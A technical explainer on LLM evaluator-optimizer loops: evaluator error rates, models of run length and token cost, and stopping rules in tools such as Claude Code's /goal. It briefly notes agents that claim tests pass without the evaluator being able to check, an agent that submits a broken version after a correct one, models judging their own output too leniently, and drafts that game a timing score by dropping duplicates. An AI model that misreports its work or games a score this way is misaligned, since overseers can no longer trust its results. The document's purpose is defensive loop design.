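Suppose the sample has 100 bad outputs and 100 good ones, and the evaluator passes 12 of the bad and rejects 20 of the good. The rates are 12% and 20%, but another sample would give slightly different numbers. A standard shortcut for a 95% interval adds two to the number of errors and four to the number of outputs, *n*:

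*p* = (errors + 2) / (*n* + 4)

interval = *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / (*n* + 4))

The false-accept rate then lies between about 7% and 20%, and the false-reject rate between 13% and 29%. With only 20 bad outputs, the true false-accept rate could still be as high as 19% even if the check accepted none of them.

The share of accepted outputs that are bad depends on the quality of the drafts as well as the false-accept rate. If 70% of first drafts are good, this evaluator passes 56 good drafts and 3.6 bad ones in every 100, so about 6% of the drafts it passes are bad. That share rises to 26% if only 30% of first drafts are good, and it changes with further rounds.

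Once the developer knows both error rates, they can estimate the quality of a new batch without labelling it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that statisticians devised for screening tests:

share that is good = (share passed − false-accept rate) / (1 − false-accept rate − false-reject rate)

If the evaluator above passes 59.6% of a large batch, the estimated share of good outputs is (0.596 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.12 − 0.20), or 70%. In one of the paper's examples, about 200 labelled outputs were enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. The method starts with ten good and ten bad outputs, then divides the remaining labels between the two groups to make this interval as narrow as possible. A developer who is mainly worried about false accepts should use more of the labels on bad outputs, because only a bad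 output can be falsely accepted.

The formula becomes unstable when the two error rates add up to nearly 100%, because it divides by a number close to zero. It also assumes the evaluator has the same error rates on the new batch as on the labelled sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming this across different models without evidence, so a new generator needs fresh labels. The assumption is even weaker for drafts the generator has already revised in response to the evaluator's feedback.

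## Estimating how long the loop will run

The error rates from a labelled sample also help to predict how long a run will take. A round ends in acceptance when the evaluator passes a good draft or a bad one. The chance of this is the *pass probability*, *q*:

*q* = share of good drafts × (1 − false-reject rate) + share of bad drafts × false-accept rate

Suppose an evaluator rejects 5% of good drafts and passes 10% of bad ones. On an easy task, where half the drafts are good, the probability *q* that a draft passes is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10, or 0.525. On a hard task, where only 5% are good, *q* is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 0.1425. Most of the drafts that pass on the hard task are bad, but they still end the loop.

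Even if the developer knows *q*, the number of rounds in a particular run is random, like the number of die rolls it takes to get a six. A language model generates text partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce a working program on one run and a broken one on the next.

### The same chance in every round

In the simplest model, *q* stays the same in every round and earlier rounds don't affect later ones. The chance that the loop is still running after *n* rounds is then (1 − *q*)^*n*, because the evaluator must reject *n* outputs in a row. The number of rounds therefore follows a geometric distribution.

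The mean number of rounds is 1/*q*. In 1,000 rounds of the hard task, about 142 end in acceptance, so a run takes about seven rounds on average. Percentiles show how much run lengths vary. The 95th percentile, for example, is the number of rounds within which 95% of runs finish.

| Rounds needed | Easy task (*q* = 0.525) | Hard task (*q* = 0.1425) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.9 | 7.0 |
| Median | 1 | 5 |
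| 95th percentile | 5 | 20 |
| 99th percentile | 7 | 30 |

Half the runs on the hard task finish within five rounds, but one in twenty needs 20 or more. The number of rounds at any percentile is ln(share still running) / ln(1 − *q*), rounded up. For the 95th percentile of the hard task, ln(0.05) / ln(0.8575) is 19.5, which rounds up to 20.

In this model, past failures don't change the expected number of remaining rounds. After ten rejections on the hard task, the loop still needs seven more rounds on average, the same as at the start.

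### When some tasks are harder than others

Developers rarely know *q* for a single task. They are more likely to know the share of all first drafts that pass. If half pass and they conclude that the average run takes two rounds, they are assuming that every task has a pass probability of 0.5. The same 50% could come from a mixture of tasks that nearly always pass and tasks that hardly ever do.

If *q* differs from task to task and is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, half the tasks still finish in round one. The share still running after *n* rounds is the average of (1 − *q*)^*n* over all values of *q*, which is 1/(*n* + 1), so one task in 20 is still running after 19 rounds.

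Without a cap, the mean number of rounds is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., a sum that grows without limit, so the mean is infinite. Every task with a *q* above zero still finishes eventually, but the average keeps climbing as the batch grows, because the batch eventually includes a task so hard that it takes more rounds than thousands of others combined. With a cap of 10 rounds the mean is 2.9, and with a cap of 100 it is 5.2.

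Here a task that has failed several times is probably a hard one, so each failure lowers the estimated chance that the next round passes. After *n* rejections, that chance is 1/(*n* + 2). A task that has failed 19 times has a 1 in 21 chance of passing the next round, and an even chance of failing at least 20 more rounds.

A more general model draws *q* from a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. The average pass probability is α/(α + β). A smaller α puts more tasks close to zero, where they almost never pass. The main results are:

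share still running after *n* rounds = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + *n* − 1)/(α + β + *n* − 1)

chance of passing the next round after *n* failures = α/(α + β + *n*)

mean rounds = (α + β − 1)/(α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise

After many rounds, the share of loops still running shrinks roughly in proportion to *n*^(−α). This power law falls much more slowly than the geometric distribution. In every row of the next table, half of first drafts pass.

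| How *q* varies between tasks | Still running after 10 rounds | 95th percentile | Mean, cap of 10 | Mean, cap of 100 | Mean, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Mostly near 0.5 (α = β = 2) | 3.8% | 9 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3 |
| Uniform (α = β = 1) | 9.1% | 19 | 2.9 | 5.2 | Infinite |
| Mostly near 0 or 1 (α = β = 0.5) | 17.6% | 128 | 3.5 | 11.3 | Infinite |

The average pass rate of first drafts is therefore a poor predictor of how long the longest runs will be, which depends on how many tasks have a *q* close to zero.

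### Evidence from repeated attempts

Experiments with repeated attempts show the same pattern. When language models make many independent attempts at a set of tasks, the overall share of failures often falls as a power law, much more slowly than the exponential fall that simple probability predicts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) sets out to explain this difference.

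Schaeffer and colleagues looked at each task separately, using earlier data on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests that testers had tried to get models to answer. On every task, failures fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The power law appeared only in the average, because a few tasks had very low success rates and made up most of the remaining failures. They also proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law if and only if the distribution of success rates follows one near zero. The success rates for Llama 3 8B did not, since testers got it to answer every request within their budget, and its failures fell faster than any power law.

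*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar et al., 2026) estimates α for two coding workloads. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on HumanEval's 164 short programming problems, α was 0.34. For an agent running DeepSeek-Coder-V2 on repair tasks from real software projects, it was 0.12. Both values are well below 1, so the mean number of attempts would be infinite without a cap. Once the number of attempts is already large, doubling it solves only about 21% of the remaining HumanEval problems and 8% of the remaining repair tasks.

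These are old or small models, and the estimates come from at most 100 attempts per HumanEval problem and 250 per repair. Two stronger models solved nearly all of HumanEval in so few rounds that the team didn't report an α for them. A developer therefore needs an estimate for the model and tasks that the loop will use.

Meir and colleagues give a simple method for estimating α, which is to attempt every task once, remove those that pass, and repeat with the rest. After each round, the number of tasks that entered it is divided by the number that passed. These ratios, plotted against the round number, should form a line with a slope of 1/α. For example, if 1,000 tasks shrink to 500, then 333, then 250, the ratios are about 2, 3 and 4, so the slope is 1 and α is 1. The ratio becomes erratic when few tasks are left, so the line should be fitted only to rounds that many tasks entered.

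Some tasks may be impossible to pass. The specification may contradict itself, or a test may require a function name that appears in neither the description nor the error message. If 5% of tasks are impossible and the cap is 20 rounds, those tasks alone contribute one round to the batch average.

### How feedback changes the chances

After a rejection, the generator receives its earlier draft and a reason for the rejection, which can raise or lower the chance of passing the next round. The models so far leave out this effect because they treat each round as a fresh attempt.

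*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) tracks how models repair programs that fail their tests. On one HumanEval problem, Llama 3.1 8B failed three times in a row and then passed. On another, Scout got a type error, a failed test and another type error before passing, and it restructured its program along the way. On 50 harder problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved none before repair and 16% after it, which would have been impossible if *q* were zero in every round.

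But the feedback can also stop helping. Llama 3.1 8B failed all five attempts at a third HumanEval problem, making the same kind of error each time. Gu and colleagues similarly saw Gemini 2.5 Pro return identical code in several attempts. Once a model repeats itself, *q* for the next round may be close to zero, even if a fresh start would have a fair chance of success.

*The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) models the loss of effectiveness as exponential decay:

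effectiveness at attempt *t* = initial effectiveness × e^(−λ*t*)

Effectiveness halves every ln(2)/λ attempts, so a larger λ means a faster decline. Suppose *q* starts at 0.4 and halves each round, to 0.2, 0.1 and so on. About 60% of runs pass within five rounds, and almost all the rest never pass, because the chances in all later rounds add up to very little. In the geometric model, by contrast, every run passes if it continues long enough.

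*Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025) also reports exponential decay. It measures the share of the remaining unsolved problems that each attempt solves. For a 2023 version of GPT-4, this share was close to zero by the third attempt, while a small Qwen model made useful gains through the fifth.

The share of remaining tasks that pass each round can also fall because the easier tasks pass first, even if feedback still works as well as before. In the uniform model above, the share falls from 1/2 in round one to 1/3 in round two and 1/4 in round three, although no task's own chance of passing changes. To separate the two explanations, a developer can take tasks that have failed three rounds and try both a fourth revision and a fresh first draft on each. If the fresh drafts pass more often, the history in the prompt is probably making the model less likely to succeed.

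### From rounds to tokens

Cost can grow faster than the number of rounds. In Anthropic's cookbook loop, each new drafting call includes every earlier draft. Round two re-reads one draft, round three re-reads two, and so on. For *N* rounds with drafts of equal length, the total is:

tokens re-read = draft length × *N* × (*N* − 1) / 2

If each draft is 1,000 tokens long and the generator receives all earlier drafts each round, it processes 10,000 tokens of earlier drafts over five rounds and 190,000 over 20, or 19 times as many tokens for four times as many rounds. These totals exclude the task description, the feedback and the evaluator's calls.

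Putting the mean number of rounds into this formula underestimates the average number of tokens re-read. For the hard task, the formula gives 21,000 tokens at the mean of seven rounds, but the true average is (1 − *q*)/*q*², or about 42 drafts and 42,000 tokens. Long runs raise the average because the number of tokens re-read grows with the square of the number of rounds.

The gap between growth in rounds and growth in re-reading is wider when tasks vary in difficulty. In the uniform model, raising the cap from 10 rounds to 100 less than doubles the mean number of rounds, from 2.9 to 5.2, but increases the mean number of tokens re-read more than 13 times, from about 7,100 to 94,800.

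Providers charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads, and they often discount *cached* text, which the model has recently processed as part of an earlier prompt. At GPT-5's launch prices, a million tokens cost $1.25 to read, $0.125 to read from the cache and $10 to write. Twenty drafts of 1,000 tokens would cost 20 cents to write, plus about 24 cents to re-read earlier drafts at the full price or 2.4 cents from the cache. Caches expire, sometimes after only five minutes, so a slow test suite between drafts could mean paying the full price.

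A loop can avoid most of this growth by sending only the latest draft, which would reduce the re-reading over 20 rounds to 19,000 tokens. The generator would then have no record of its earlier drafts.

Coding agents accumulate text in the same way within a single round. Each time the agent reads a file or runs a command, the program adds the result to the history and sends the whole history back to the model. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents at the software company JetBrains and found that the median call sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received.

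### How much coding agents vary

The amount of work in each round also varies. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* with eight models on the 500 repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Each model attempted each task four times. In an evaluator-optimizer loop, each attempt would be the drafting half of one round.

Averaged over models and repeats, the task that used the most tokens used about 7 million more than the task that used the fewest. When the same model repeated the same task, its highest token count was typically about twice its lowest, and in extreme cases 30 times its lowest.

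Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) used a setup closer to an evaluator-optimizer loop in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*. Five models wrote programs for 100 contest problems in each of four programming languages. The agents could run all the tests, and each had up to 40 turns and 10 minutes. A few hard problems took so many tokens that the team reported medians rather than means. After the team controlled for programming language, differences between problems accounted for 73% to 97% of the variance in tokens written, depending on the model. The mixed-difficulty model would predict this.

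Wu and colleagues also ran the tests on every version that the agents saved, and found that some agents kept working after they had a correct program. In Python, a Gemma model typically wrote 1,820 tokens to reach its first passing version and 3,628 more afterwards. In one run, it tried to make a correct program faster, broke it, repaired it, and finally submitted a broken version. Running the tests after every saved version could have stopped the loop at the first pass. If the loop waits for the agent to finish its turn, it uses the extra tokens and may lose the correct version.

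Cost varies less between repeats of one task than between different tasks. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran one model, Kimi K3, on five repair tasks, with twelve descriptions of each task, three levels of thinking effort and 15 repeats of every combination. The typical spread between repeats was a factor of 1.34, so about two thirds of runs cost between 0.75 and 1.34 times the usual amount. If the logarithms of the costs follow a bell curve, the most expensive of four runs would cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, close to the factor of two that Bai and colleagues found.

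However, Kimi K3 solved four of Smékal's five tasks at least 98% of the time, so we can learn little from his runs about tasks that a model struggles to finish. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) give a better idea of how common outliers are. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, they ran Claude Code ten times on each of 33 tasks in two versions of the surrounding code. Before averaging, they removed the 9.7% of runs that were more than 50% above or below their group's median. This makes sense when comparing two versions of a codebase, but a developer's budget has to cover the outliers too.

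Runs that cost more don't succeed much more often. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four repeats of each task by cost, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the models viewed and edited the same files again much more often. Models also used more tokens on the 100 tasks that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. GPT-5 used under half a million more, while Kimi K2 used about 2 million more. OpenAI's audit found faulty tests in this benchmark, so some of the recorded failures may have been correct repairs, but that wouldn't explain why the models kept revisiting the same files.

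### Predicting the cost of a particular task

Expert estimates of difficulty help only a little. Of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task expected to take over an hour.

Asking the agent to predict its own token use isn't much better. Bai and colleagues let each model inspect the code and make a prediction before starting. The correlation between predicted and actual use never exceeded 0.39 (where 1 is a perfect linear relationship), and every model tended to guess too low. Two older Claude models spent more than twice as much on the prediction as on the task.

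A trial run can predict a new task's cost better than results from other tasks. When Smékal predicted the cost of each of his five tasks from the other four, the typical error was 161%. One trial run on the new task, costing 11 cents, reduced that error to 36%. Multiplying the prediction by 1.9 was then enough to cover 90% of the combinations of description and thinking effort. Ten trial runs reduced that multiplier only to 1.7. These margins apply to the typical cost of each combination, so a single run needs a larger one.

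Cost per success is harder to estimate than cost alone. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that, in repeated benchmark runs, dividing cost by the success rate generally made the results noisier because the success rate also varies between runs.

### Timeouts, queues and budgets

The most direct way to estimate how long the loop will run is to try it on a sample of real tasks and record the rounds, time and tokens each run takes. Runs that reach the cap should be kept and marked as unfinished, because leaving them out would remove the hardest tasks from the sample. The sample also needs to be large enough to include long runs. It takes 59 runs to be 95% sure that at least one is longer than the true 95th percentile.

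If each round of the hard task takes 30 seconds, the mean run lasts three and a half minutes, but a timeout of that length would cut off about a third of runs. A promised completion time would have to be ten minutes for 95% of runs to meet it, and fifteen minutes for 99%.

When a job depends on several loops, the developer has to plan for an even higher percentile. If ten hard tasks run in parallel and the user needs all ten results, the chance that every task finishes within 20 rounds is 62%. To be 95% sure that all ten finish, the developer has to allow each task 35 rounds.

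Long runs also delay the tasks behind them. If tasks arrive at random and a single worker handles them one at a time, queueing theory gives the average wait before a task starts:

average wait = *u* / (1 − *u*) × mean of *N*² / (2 × mean of *N*)

Here *u* is the share of time the worker is busy and *N* is the number of rounds a task takes, assuming all rounds take equally long. Suppose the worker is busy 80% of the time. If every task took exactly 5.2 rounds, the average wait would be about 10 rounds. In the uniform model with a cap of 100, tasks also average 5.2 rounds, but the average wait is about 75 rounds.

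When a whole batch is waiting at the start, the order of work also matters. Meir and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on 1,319 school mathematics problems and compared finishing each problem before starting the next with giving every unsolved problem one attempt in turn. After 1,319 attempts, the first method had solved 34% of the problems and the second 81%. Both eventually reached the same total, but taking turns kept the hard problems from delaying the easy ones. The paper's proof assumes independent attempts. In a small test where the model also saw its previous wrong answer, taking turns solved about as many problems.

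For a large batch, the budget per task can be closer to the mean because short runs offset long ones. A single hard task needs 20 rounds for 95% confidence, but 100 such tasks need only about 810 in total, or about eight each. The budget should use a high percentile of the batch's total cost rather than the sum of high percentiles for each task. A program can estimate this percentile by randomly sampling thousands of batches from the recorded runs and adding up the cost of each batch. This works only if the runs have a cap; otherwise, a single task could use up the whole budget.

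Budgets for teams are harder to predict because people also differ in how they use the tools. Agarwal and colleagues followed 404 JetBrains engineers for five weeks and grouped the engineers' weeks by the number of code changes submitted. Within each group, the 90th percentile of token use was 39 to 240 times the 10th. Much of this variation reflects how heavily each engineer uses agents, and the heaviest users stayed largely the same throughout. A company can therefore forecast next month's bill better from each engineer's past use than from how much code it expects them to produce.

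## Setting the stopping rule and choosing which draft to return

A working loop needs several stopping rules, because each ends runs that the others would let continue. A developer would usually start by ending a run when the evaluator accepts a draft or the run reaches a set limit, then add rules for runs that make no progress, runs whose quality has levelled off, impossible tasks, and problems that need a person.

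Claude Code's `/goal` command uses most of these rules, as described in Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*. The user types a condition, such as `/goal all tests in test/auth pass and the lint step is clean`, and the agent starts work with the condition as its instructions. After each turn, which may include many edits and commands, the program sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model (Claude Haiku by default). This evaluator returns "not yet met", "met" or "impossible", with a short reason. If the verdict is "not yet met", the agent takes another turn with the reason as guidance. Either of the other verdicts ends the run.

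### Acceptance

Stopping when the evaluator accepts a draft avoids spending money on revising work that is already good enough. This rule fails if the evaluator accepts a bad draft or never accepts any draft, like the cookbook judge, which could return a PASS only when it had no more suggestions.

Under `/goal`, the evaluator reads only the conversation and can't open files or run tests. If the agent runs the tests, their output appears in the conversation, but if the agent merely writes that they pass, the evaluator can't check the claim. Anthropic therefore advises users to name one measurable end state, the command that proves it, and anything that must not change, such as other test files. Osmani (2026) warns in *Practical Loop Engineering* that this evaluator checks only whether the conversation satisfies the stated rules, so he has a second agent review the quality of the work.

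Developers who don't want to rely on the conversation can use a Stop hook, a setting that makes Claude Code run a script after every turn. The script can run the tests itself.

OpenAI Codex's version of `/goal` has no separate evaluator. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the goal's text is both the starting prompt and the criterion the working model uses to decide whether the task is complete. The model's instructions require it to compare the goal with concrete evidence, such as files and test results, before marking the goal complete. Willison (2026) reports in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* that OpenAI seems to have built the feature mainly from two prompts that the program adds at the end of a turn.

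The Codex model can reopen files and rerun tests before it decides, but it is judging its own work, and Pombal and colleagues found that some models are too lenient with their own output. Claude Code's evaluator is separate from the agent that did the work, but it depends on what that agent has put in the conversation.

### A cap

A cap on the loop's length ends runs in which the evaluator would never accept a draft. It is the only stopping rule that guarantees the loop will end, and it does so only if ordinary code enforces it.

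Users of `/goal` set a turn limit by writing it into the condition, for example "or stop after 20 turns". The agent reports its progress against the limit, and the evaluator decides from the conversation whether the agent has reached it. The limit therefore depends on two language models counting turns correctly. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* (2026) recommends explicit limits such as "stop after 5 tries".

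Because the condition contains "or", a run that has used up its 20 turns arguably satisfies it, even if the tests still fail. Anthropic does not specify which verdict the evaluator should return in that case, so anyone who counts "met" verdicts as successes should also check the evaluator's reasons.

In Codex, a goal can be active, paused, complete or budget-limited, and OpenAI states that reaching the budget is not the same as completing the objective. When the budget runs out, the agent should stop substantive work, summarize its progress and any blockers, and identify the next useful step.

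A limit on rounds does not limit tokens or time, because one agent turn can use many times as much of either as another. A loop needs separate caps on rounds, tokens, and time.

A developer can choose the number of rounds by comparing the cost of another round with its expected value. Suppose a correct output is worth $1 and a round costs 5 cents. If pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, a task that has failed 18 times has a 1 in 20 chance of passing the next round, which makes that round worth 5 cents on average, the same as its cost. The cap should be 18 rounds, or fewer if the evaluator accepts some incorrect outputs.

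A cap also cuts off some runs that would have succeeded. With a cap of 10 rounds, 9% of tasks in the same mixture remain unfinished, and half of those would pass within another 11 rounds.

### No progress

A no-progress rule ends a run that repeats itself. The program can store each draft with its list of failed tests and stop when the same pair comes up again. It should compare each draft with all earlier ones, because a loop can alternate between two drafts that each fix the other's fault.

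Claude Code monitors tool use instead. If the agent replies to the evaluator for several turns in a row without using a tool, the program stops the loop, prints a warning and returns control to the user. Codex is stricter and suppresses the next automatic turn after just one turn without a tool call.

Neither rule would stop an agent that keeps running the same failing command, because every run counts as tool use. Osmani suggests stopping when a command gives the same result for the third time.

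That rule can end a run that is only waiting, because a command that checks on a slow job should return the same result until the job finishes. Claude Code allows for this by skipping the evaluation while a background task is running. After 30 minutes, it prompts the agent to check the task's output and fix or stop anything that is stuck. It repeats the prompt an hour later, and every two hours after that.

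When a loop stalls, the program doesn't have to give up. It can clear the history and try one fresh draft.

### A plateau in quality

Drafts can keep changing without getting better. A plateau rule stops the loop when the score has not improved for several rounds, or when the drafts have almost stopped changing. Osmani includes one in a `/goal` condition for speeding up a web page, telling the agent to abort after two consecutive turns without improvement.

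Stopping after two rounds without improvement may be too early. If each round has a 30% chance of improving the score, two in a row will fail 49% of the time, even though the loop is still making progress. Waiting for five such rounds reduces that to 17%, but wastes more rounds when the loop has stalled.

*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) compares a plateau rule with simpler ones. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one passage. The model received about four passages per question, some of them irrelevant. The same model also criticised the answers and scored their quality from 0 to 1.

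To measure change, a program converted each draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The rule was to stop when the distance between successive embeddings stayed below 0.06 for two rounds in a row, or after six rounds. Shrivastava tuned the rule on 20 questions and tested it on 60 others. For each question, the model produced all six drafts once, and Shrivastava then worked out where each rule would have stopped, so the comparison used the same drafts for every rule.

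| Stopping rule | Mean rounds | Tokens, compared with six rounds | Change in quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always six rounds | 6.0 | – | – |
| Critic approves | 6.0 | Same | 0 |
| Drafts stop changing | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Always three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| One draft | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Critic approves, drafts stop changing, or judge's score stops rising | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
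| Best round, chosen in hindsight | 2.7 | +170% | +0.115 |

Ending the loop when the drafts stopped changing saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality. But always stopping after three rounds saved more, and one draft did at least as well as six. The rule therefore looks useful only when compared with a baseline that uses most of its tokens on drafts that don't improve the result.

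The critic could end the loop by beginning its reply with "APPROVED", but it never ended a run early. A stopping check has to cost less than the rounds it saves. The combined rule stopped soonest of the three adaptive rules, but it cost more than twice as much as running all six rounds because it called the judge after every draft.

One of Shrivastava's examples is the question "Are both Cypress and Ajuga genera?", whose answer is no. The first draft had 16 words and the fourth had 162. The drafts' quality scores were 0.54, 0.62, 0.64 and 0.62. The rule stopped at the fourth draft, so it returned a longer answer with a slightly lower score than the third.

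The evidence is limited because it comes from a single-author paper about one small model, whose scores as a judge were noisy. When Shrivastava tested whether the loss of quality was smaller than 0.02, only the single draft passed, and the results for the plateau rule and for three rounds were inconclusive. HotpotQA answers are also short, so revision had little to improve.

A plateau rule can stop at a wrong answer if the model has settled on one. To reduce this risk, *TASR* (2026), a rule for systems that search for new evidence between answers, stops the loop only if the answer matches the previous round's and its estimated chance of being correct is above 25%. The estimate is calibrated on 100 questions for each model. Embeddings are also a poor way to compare drafts of code, because changing `<` to `<=` may fix the program while barely altering its text.

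### An "impossible" verdict

If the evaluator cannot declare a task impossible, every impossible task runs to the cap. When Claude Code's evaluator judges that the condition can never be met, the program clears the goal and records a failure with the reason. In Codex, no independent model gives this verdict. OpenAI recommends including a "blocked stop condition" in the goal to specify when the agent should give up and what it should report.

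The model may give up on a hard task that it could have finished. Asking the evaluator after every turn makes this more likely. If the evaluator has a 1% chance of wrongly returning "impossible" each time, it has an 18% chance of doing so at least once in 20 turns. An evaluator that reads only the conversation may also repeat the agent's mistaken claim that the task can't be done.

It is safer to ask whether the task is impossible only after the loop has stalled, and to require evidence, such as a quotation of two conflicting requirements. The developer can test this check on tasks that people have already solved, where any answer of "impossible" is an error.

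### Handover to a person

Claude Code clears the goal and prints a warning when a problem needs a person's help: a failed login, an account out of credit, a conversation too long to compress, or an unavailable model. It keeps the goal active after temporary errors, such as an overloaded server.

A useful handover saves the person from reading the whole log. OpenAI suggests asking the agent to report the approaches it tried, the evidence it gathered, what blocked it, and the input it needs next.

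Handovers take people's time, and the cap determines how many there are. If a company runs 1,000 tasks a day and 9% reach the cap, there are 90 handovers. At ten minutes each, they take 15 hours, so the people handling them may start to approve work without reading it. Osmani nearly did this himself. He had an agent study competing products and prepare changes to his own. He read its research but almost published the changes without looking closely at the code. The changes would have made the product more complicated for little benefit. He now closely watches any task that involves logins, security or finance, even if it has a clear stopping condition.

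The rules fit together like this:

```
repeat up to 18 times:
    if the run is over its time or token limit:
        hand over, "limit reached"
    draft = generate(task, history)
    verdict = evaluate(task, draft)
    if verdict is PASS:
        return draft, "accepted"
    if the draft repeats an earlier one, or 5 rounds bring no better score:
        first time:   clear the history and start afresh
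        second time:  ask whether the task is impossible, then hand over
hand over, "limit reached"
```

The program always reports why it stopped, so nobody can mistake the last draft of a failed run for an accepted one.

### Whether another draft is worth its price

If the evaluator gives scores, the developer can set the acceptance threshold by weighing the likely gain from another draft against its cost. Economists study this choice as the Pandora's box problem, in which a person pays to open boxes with unknown prizes, one at a time, and may keep only the best prize found. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) treats each independent draft as a box and its score as the prize.

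The solution is a threshold, τ, at which the expected gain from one more draft equals its cost, *c*:

average of max(score − τ, 0) = *c*

The loop stops as soon as the best score so far reaches τ.

Suppose each draft's score is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and the developer considers the cost of a draft equivalent to 2 points. If the best score so far is 70, the next draft has a 30% chance of beating it, by 15 points on average. The expected gain is 4.5 points, so the loop should continue. At 90, the expected gain is 10% of 5 points, or 0.5, so the loop should stop. At 80, the expected gain is 20% of 10 points, or 2, which equals the cost of a draft, so the stopping threshold is 80.

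On average, this rule takes five drafts and returns one that scores 90, or 80 after the deduction for each draft. The best fixed number of drafts is six, which leaves only about 74 points after deductions, because the program generates all six even when the first one scores 95.

The threshold stays the same however many drafts have failed, because money already spent doesn't affect how the next draft will score. But this assumes the developer knows the range of scores. In practice, a string of poor drafts suggests that the task is hard and that a score of 80 may be out of reach. Kalayci and colleagues therefore estimate the threshold during the run, starting with an optimistic value and adjusting it as scores come in. On two collections of chat prompts, their method matched the scores achieved by generating a fixed number of drafts, while generating 15 to 35% fewer.

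Checking results after every draft can also mislead, because an ordinary significance test assumes a fixed sample size. A program that repeats the test after each answer and stops at the first favourable result will be wrong more often than the test's stated error rate. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses a test that allows for repeated checking. Its program groups a model's answers by meaning and updates the test after each one. This took 61.7% less computing time than generating a fixed number of answers. The answers were right 78.0% of the time overall, and 94.5% of the time when the test certified them.

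Each revision depends on the one before, so revisions aren't independent drafts. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) derives a stopping rule for this case, using a loop that keeps the best draft so far. If better drafts leave less room for improvement, as they did in the paper's data, the best rule is again one fixed threshold. The loop should stop when the expected improvement from one more round is worth no more than the round costs.

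Hammar and colleagues tested this with three inexpensive models that revised programs to make them use less time and memory. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four of ten rounds, while the cost rose steadily. On 50 new problems, the threshold balanced score and cost better than any fixed number of rounds from one to six, for all three models. The developer still has to decide how much money a higher score is worth. The same tests guided the revisions and produced the final scores, so the experiment shows how to get a high score at low cost, which is useful only if the score reflects how well the program meets the requirement.

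The evaluator may also be wrong, and a revision may spoil a good draft. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) allows for both. After each evaluation, the program estimates the chance that the current draft is right. It revises only if that chance is below the break-even point from the pilot, *r* / (*r* + *d*), where *r* is the share of wrong drafts that revision repairs and *d* is the share of right drafts that it spoils.

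If 70% of first drafts are good and the evaluator passes 12% of bad drafts and rejects 20% of good ones, an accepted draft has a 94% chance of being good and a rejected one has a 35% chance. If revision repairs 30% of bad drafts and spoils 5% of good ones, the break-even point is 86%, so the program should return accepted drafts and revise rejected ones. But if revision repairs 20% and spoils 60%, the break-even point is 25%, and the program should return even a rejected draft, because revision is more likely to spoil it than repair it.

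In a stress test with mismatched prompts, five compulsory revisions reduced a small Qwen model's accuracy on 500 school mathematics problems from 70.0% to 11.6%. The new stopping rule ended revision after 0.72 rounds on average and reached 72.2%, which was not significantly better than never revising. Under more favourable conditions, five revisions raised accuracy from 74.0% to 87.5%, while the rule reached only 84.5%.

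The rule can fail badly if its estimates are wrong. With Llama 3 8B as the evaluator, accuracy was 22.3%, compared with 80.3% without revision. This evaluator accepted good drafts only about 3 percentage points more often than bad ones. The program used repeated votes, without labelled examples, to estimate the evaluator's error rates. It estimated that the evaluator rejected 8% of good drafts, but the true figure was 61%, so the loop kept revising answers that were already right.

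### Which draft to return

If the loop stops at the first acceptance, it returns the accepted draft. Choosing a draft is harder when a run reaches its limit without an acceptance, or when the loop continues after an acceptance to try for a better score.

The simplest choice is to return the last draft, which coding agents do by default because they edit files in place. But the last draft may be worse than an earlier one, as it was when answers to the school mathematics problems went through five compulsory revisions.

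Returning the first accepted draft prevents later rounds from spoiling it. But the choice then depends on one verdict, which may be a false accept.

Returning the best-scored draft can recover good work from an early round, but it relies more heavily on the judge's scores as a proxy for quality. The draft with the highest score is usually good, scored high by chance, or both. If six drafts are equally good and the judge's scores vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.09, the highest score will be about 0.11 above the average. That is nearly all of the gain Shrivastava found from choosing the best round in hindsight. Some of that gain may be real, but the experiment can't separate real improvement from chance because it used the same scores to choose the round and to measure its quality.

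Systematic errors cause more trouble than random ones. If a timing test is the only score, a program that sorts faster by dropping duplicates will always outscore a slower, correct one, and each extra draft is another chance to produce such a program.

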